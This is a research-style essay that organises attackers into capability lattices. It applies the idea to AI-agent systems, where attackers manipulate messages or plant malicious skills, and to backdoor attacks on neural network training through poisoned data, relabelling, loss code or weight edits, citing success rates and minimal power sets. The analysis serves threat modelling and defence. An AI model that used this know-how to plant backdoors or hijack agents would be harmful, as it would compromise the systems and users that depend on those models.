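The join of two attackers is the weakest attacker who dominates both, and the meet is the strongest attacker whom both dominate. For example, suppose the first axis is the percentage of the data that an attacker can change and the second is their level of knowledge. Then (3, 1) and (1, 2) are incomparable, with join (3, 2) and meet (1, 1). If each axis is a power that an attacker either has or lacks, the join is the union of the two sets of powers, and the meet is the set of powers they share. Because every pair has a join and a meet, the order is a lattice.

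Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, use an order of this kind for a system in which AI agents can run commands on a user's computer. They describe an attacker by five numbers between 0 and 1:

- network access
- ability to manipulate the messages that the agents read
- ability to get malicious skills (add-on packages) into the system
- privileges on the computer itself
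- ability to obtain credentials, such as passwords and access keys

Jamshidi and colleagues say that dominance orders these attackers into a "capability lattice", and that a vulnerability open to one attacker is open to every attacker who dominates it. This property, called monotonicity, lets a researcher raise one capability at a time, keep the others fixed, and record when a defence first fails.

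They assert monotonicity and don't test it directly. It is the containment argument in another form, so it depends on the same conditions.

### Lattices in protocol analysis

Researchers who study security protocols have used lattices of attackers for much longer. These protocols are fixed exchanges of messages, such as the one a browser uses to confirm it has reached the right bank. Verification software checks whether a protocol achieves its goal against a given type of attacker. Basin and Cremers studied attackers who can compromise keys or a session's internal state, and Jacomme and Kremer studied attackers who can infect devices. With a lattice of such attackers, the software can identify exactly which ones a protocol withstands.

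Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Trust a Few*, instead look for the least that a protocol must assume. In one of their examples, B sends A a new random number, and A encrypts it with one secret key, then again with another, and returns it. An attacker with both keys can forge the reply, and if B reuses a number, an attacker can replay an old reply. The protocol therefore has two minimal sets of assumptions, {first key secret, new number} and {second key secret, new number}, and neither is weaker than the other.

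The general method is to list, for each attack, the assumptions that would stop it. A set of assumptions is sufficient if it includes at least one from every attack's list. Adding an assumption can only rule out attacks, so once a program finds a sufficient set, it can skip every larger set that contains it. In tests with six possible assumptions, and therefore 64 sets, Mittal and Thakkar's program needed between 2 and 13 queries to find every minimal sufficient set. They also applied the analysis to their model of a repair to the Kerberos login system, and found that the client could authenticate the server without one of the stated assumptions.

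### Sixty-four backdoor attackers

None of these works arranges backdoor attackers in a lattice, but the method carries over. Consider six powers over one training run:

- **data:** add or alter examples, which the victim then labels correctly
- **labels:** change the labels of existing examples
- **batch order:** choose which examples go into each batch
- **loss code:** alter the code that computes the loss
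- **architecture:** alter the layout of the network
- **weights:** edit the finished weights

An attacker can have any combination of these six powers, so there are 2⁶ = 64 types of attacker. We assume that all of them can present the trigger and that the victim uses no defences. If presenting the trigger were a seventh power, there would be 128 types, and every successful attacker would need it.

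The result depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to give a chosen answer more often than not, and will accept any trigger that works. Five of the six powers can be enough alone. Someone who contributes data can use clean-label poisoning, someone who writes the loss code can use the blind attack, and someone who edits the weights can insert a backdoor directly. Someone who controls the batches and sees the model can use Shumailov and colleagues' flag-like pattern. Someone who controls only the labels can relabel pictures that already share some feature, which becomes the trigger, as in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*. Architecture alone hasn't been shown to be enough, because Bober-Irizar and colleagues couldn't choose the answer their backdoor produced. On this evidence 62 of the 64 attackers succeed, so the lattice does little to distinguish them.

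A harder goal separates them. Suppose the trigger must be a small pattern of the attacker's own design, it must work at least 90% of the time, and the attacker can alter no more than 1% of the examples. Five sets of powers then settle the whole lattice:

| Powers | Meets the goal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss code | yes | A nine-pixel pattern worked 99% of the time in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment. |
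| Weights | yes | DFBA's small patch worked about 100% of the time. |
| Data and labels | yes | Chen and colleagues' mislabelled pictures worked over 90% of the time with far less than 1% of the data. |
| Data, batch order and architecture | assumed no | Every picture with the pattern has its correct label. |
| Labels, batch order and architecture | assumed no | No training picture contains the pattern. |

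By monotonicity, any attacker who controls the loss code or the weights succeeds, which covers 48 of the 64 sets. Of the other 16, the four that include both data and labels also succeed. The remaining 12 fail because each is a subset of at least one of the two failing sets. Five tests are therefore enough to classify all 64 sets. The minimal sets that suffice are {loss code}, {weights} and {data, labels}.

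The victim can use the same result to decide what to protect. To stop every attacker, the victim has to secure at least one power from each minimal set. That means securing the loss code, the weights, and either the data or the labels. As with the two keys, neither option is a smaller demand than the other. A company that can't check where its pictures come from could label all of them itself.

The two "no" entries are less certain than the others, because a failed experiment rules out only the attack it tested. A protocol verifier can search every attack in its model, but nobody can do that for a neural network. An architecture with a built-in trigger detector might make clean-label poisoning much stronger, which would add {data, architecture} to the minimal sets. The lattice still shows where an experiment would be most informative. If the best available attack using data, batch order and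 architecture fails, there is little reason to test smaller subsets of the three.

The minimal sets resemble Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' list of the least power an attack needs over each asset. The lattice allows several alternative lists, which is useful because an attacker can plant a backdoor in several unrelated ways.

### Adding knowledge

Combining the 64 sets of powers with three levels of knowledge (none, partial and full) gives 192 attackers. One attacker dominates another if it has all of the other's powers and at least as much knowledge.

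Knowledge may not work like the other axes. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Google protocol that lets AI agents pay for things on a user's behalf. The paper lists 14 kinds of access, such as control of a signing key, and four kinds of knowledge, such as which language model an agent uses. In its scheme, an attacker needs access to carry out a threat, and knowledge can only make the attack easier or more likely to succeed.

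The distinction fits many backdoor attacks, but it partly depends on the success rate we require. With the flag-like pattern and batches of 32, Shumailov and colleagues' batch controller succeeded 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model, and 56% when the attacker had only a surrogate. Knowledge of the model is therefore helpful if we require a 50% success rate, but necessary if we require 80%. Knowing about a defence can matter just as much, as it did in Severi and colleagues' tests.

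Someone who can rewrite the weights can normally read them, so we exclude the 32 attackers who control the weights but know nothing about the model. This leaves 160 of the 192. The harder goal still needs only five tests. People who write the loss code, or who control both data and labels, can succeed with almost no knowledge, so we test them at the lowest level. We test people who edit the weights at the middle level. We test the two failing sets with full knowledge, because if they fail then, they also fail with less.

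The three knowledge levels also form a strict hierarchy within the lattice. A contractor who knows the starting weights and a supplier who knows the whole dataset would both count as having partial knowledge. If we instead recorded which of Hong and colleagues' four components (training data, features, algorithm and parameters) each attacker knows, there would be 64 × 16 = 1,024 attackers, and these two would be incomparable.

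### Collusion and missing attackers

Joins give a simple model of collusion. When several attackers work together, Aviv and colleagues combine their capabilities instead of defining a separate type of attacker. For example, with the six powers and the harder goal, a person who supplies pictures fails alone, and so does a person who labels them, but together they have {data, labels}, which is enough. A ladder can't represent this, because the join of two attackers on a ladder is the higher of the two, so working with someone lower would never help.

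The join covers only what colluders can do. They also have to find each other and coordinate, and each can betray the other, so a pair may be less willing to attack than one person with the same powers.

The meet of two suspects' powers is sometimes useful to investigators. If a backdoor needs only powers that both suspects have, investigators can't tell them apart by the method alone, but they can if it needs a power that only one of them has.

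If we remove unrealistic attackers, the remaining ones may not form a lattice. Suppose that only two people control both the data and the loss code. One also controls the batch order, and the other also controls the architecture. Both dominate a data contributor and a loss-code author, but neither dominates the other. The contributor and the code author then have no single weakest attacker above them, so the order is partial but not a lattice. Counting a colluding contributor and code author as one attacker solves this, since together they have exactly the union of their powers. The partial order is still enough to reduce the number of tests.

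### Weighted scores bring the ladder back

A report with 160 possible attackers is hard to use, so it is tempting to add up the axes. Jamshidi and colleagues do this with a weighted sum:

score = ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + … + ω₅a₅

The weights in the score are chosen before the experiments to reflect what matters in a particular deployment. If all the weights are positive, an attacker who dominates another never gets a lower score. But the score also ranks every incomparable pair, and the order within each of those pairs depends only on the weights.

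Their results show that such a score can be informative about one outcome and almost useless for another. The score explained 42% of the variation in how badly the system's internal security checks failed. Its correlation with how much extra authority the attacker gained was only 0.235, and with nine data points, a correlation below about 0.67 could easily be due to chance.

No choice of weights can work for every goal. Write d, l, c and w for the weights of data, labels, loss code and finished weights, and suppose an attack succeeds when the attacker's score reaches some threshold. Under the harder goal above, loss code and finished weights are each enough alone, while data and labels are not. So c and w are both at least the threshold, d and l are both below it, and

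d + l < c + w

Now suppose the backdoor must also survive when the victim retrains from scratch on the same data, with a clean copy of the code. Poisoned, mislabelled data survive this, while altered code and edited weights don't, even in combination. For the new threshold, d + l must be high enough and c + w too low, so

d + l > c + w

They can't both be true, whatever the two thresholds are. A single score therefore needs different weights for different goals, and the resulting rankings order attackers differently.

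Even when people agree on the factors, the rating can depend on how they weight them. Aviv and colleagues score threats by averaging two numbers from 0 to 10, one for ordinary software severity and one for features of AI agents. They then multiply the average by 0.97 because they assess demonstrations rather than attacks seen in real use. In one design, an attack that reuses a payment authorisation gets 8.9 and 5.0, for a final score of 6.7, which is "medium" because "high" starts at 7.0. If ordinary severity counted for 60%, the same attack would score 7.1 and be rated "high". Equal weights are not needed to keep the score between 0 and 10, since any two weights that add up to 1 would do so.

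### Persistence and blame are outcomes

Persistence and deniability differ from the six powers that serve as axes. A researcher can give an attacker control of the labels and leave everything else unchanged, but cannot simply give the attacker persistence, because it depends on where the backdoor is and on what the victim does next.

More access to a single run also doesn't necessarily make a backdoor more persistent, since a data contributor's backdoor can outlast a weight editor's. The lattice can handle this if it separates the power to change one run's copy of the data from the power to change the dataset that the victim keeps. The attackers then again differ in power, and persistence is one result of that difference.

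Deniability often falls as access rises, so a stronger attacker may be able to copy a weaker attacker's plan but not want to. We can therefore use a lattice of powers to determine whether an attacker *could* succeed, but not whether the attack would be worth the risk. If one attacker could succeed, so could any attacker above it in the lattice, provided the victim responds in the same way.

### What the ladder is good for

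Most researchers still use something close to a ladder. *SoK*, for example, describes a spectrum of access and treats knowledge as part of access. If each end of the spectrum held a single attacker, the grey-box category between them would hold the other 190 of the 192 attackers in the example above, many of them incomparable with each other.

The advantage is brevity. Three rungs fit in a sentence, and a victim can usually find their own place by asking which parts of the work they gave to someone else. The answer also limits which defences they can use. *SoK* sorts defences by stage:

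- Before training, a victim who has the dataset can clean it, choose a more robust architecture or set the starting weights securely.
- During training, a victim who runs the process can change it to resist backdoors.
- After training, a victim who has only the finished model can inspect it and try to repair it.

A victim who trains in-house on outside data can use all three kinds of defence, while one who downloads a model can use only the third unless they train it further. This matches Li and colleagues' table, where the defender's options shrink as the attacker's grow. For a victim choosing a defence, the ladder leads to much the same choice as the lattice and takes far less time to use.

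The ladder can still lead defenders to allocate their effort poorly. Nearly 60% of the defences that *SoK* reviews work after training, and 33% work during it. Defences before training and mixed approaches are rare, at less than 5%. *SoK* criticises this focus because earlier stages give defenders more effective options. A ladder might encourage it, because a defence against the attacker at the top appears to cover everyone below. Scanning the finished weights may well catch a data contributor's backdoor, but it would miss one that the compiler adds later, and a victim who relied on the ladder would have no reason to check the compiler.
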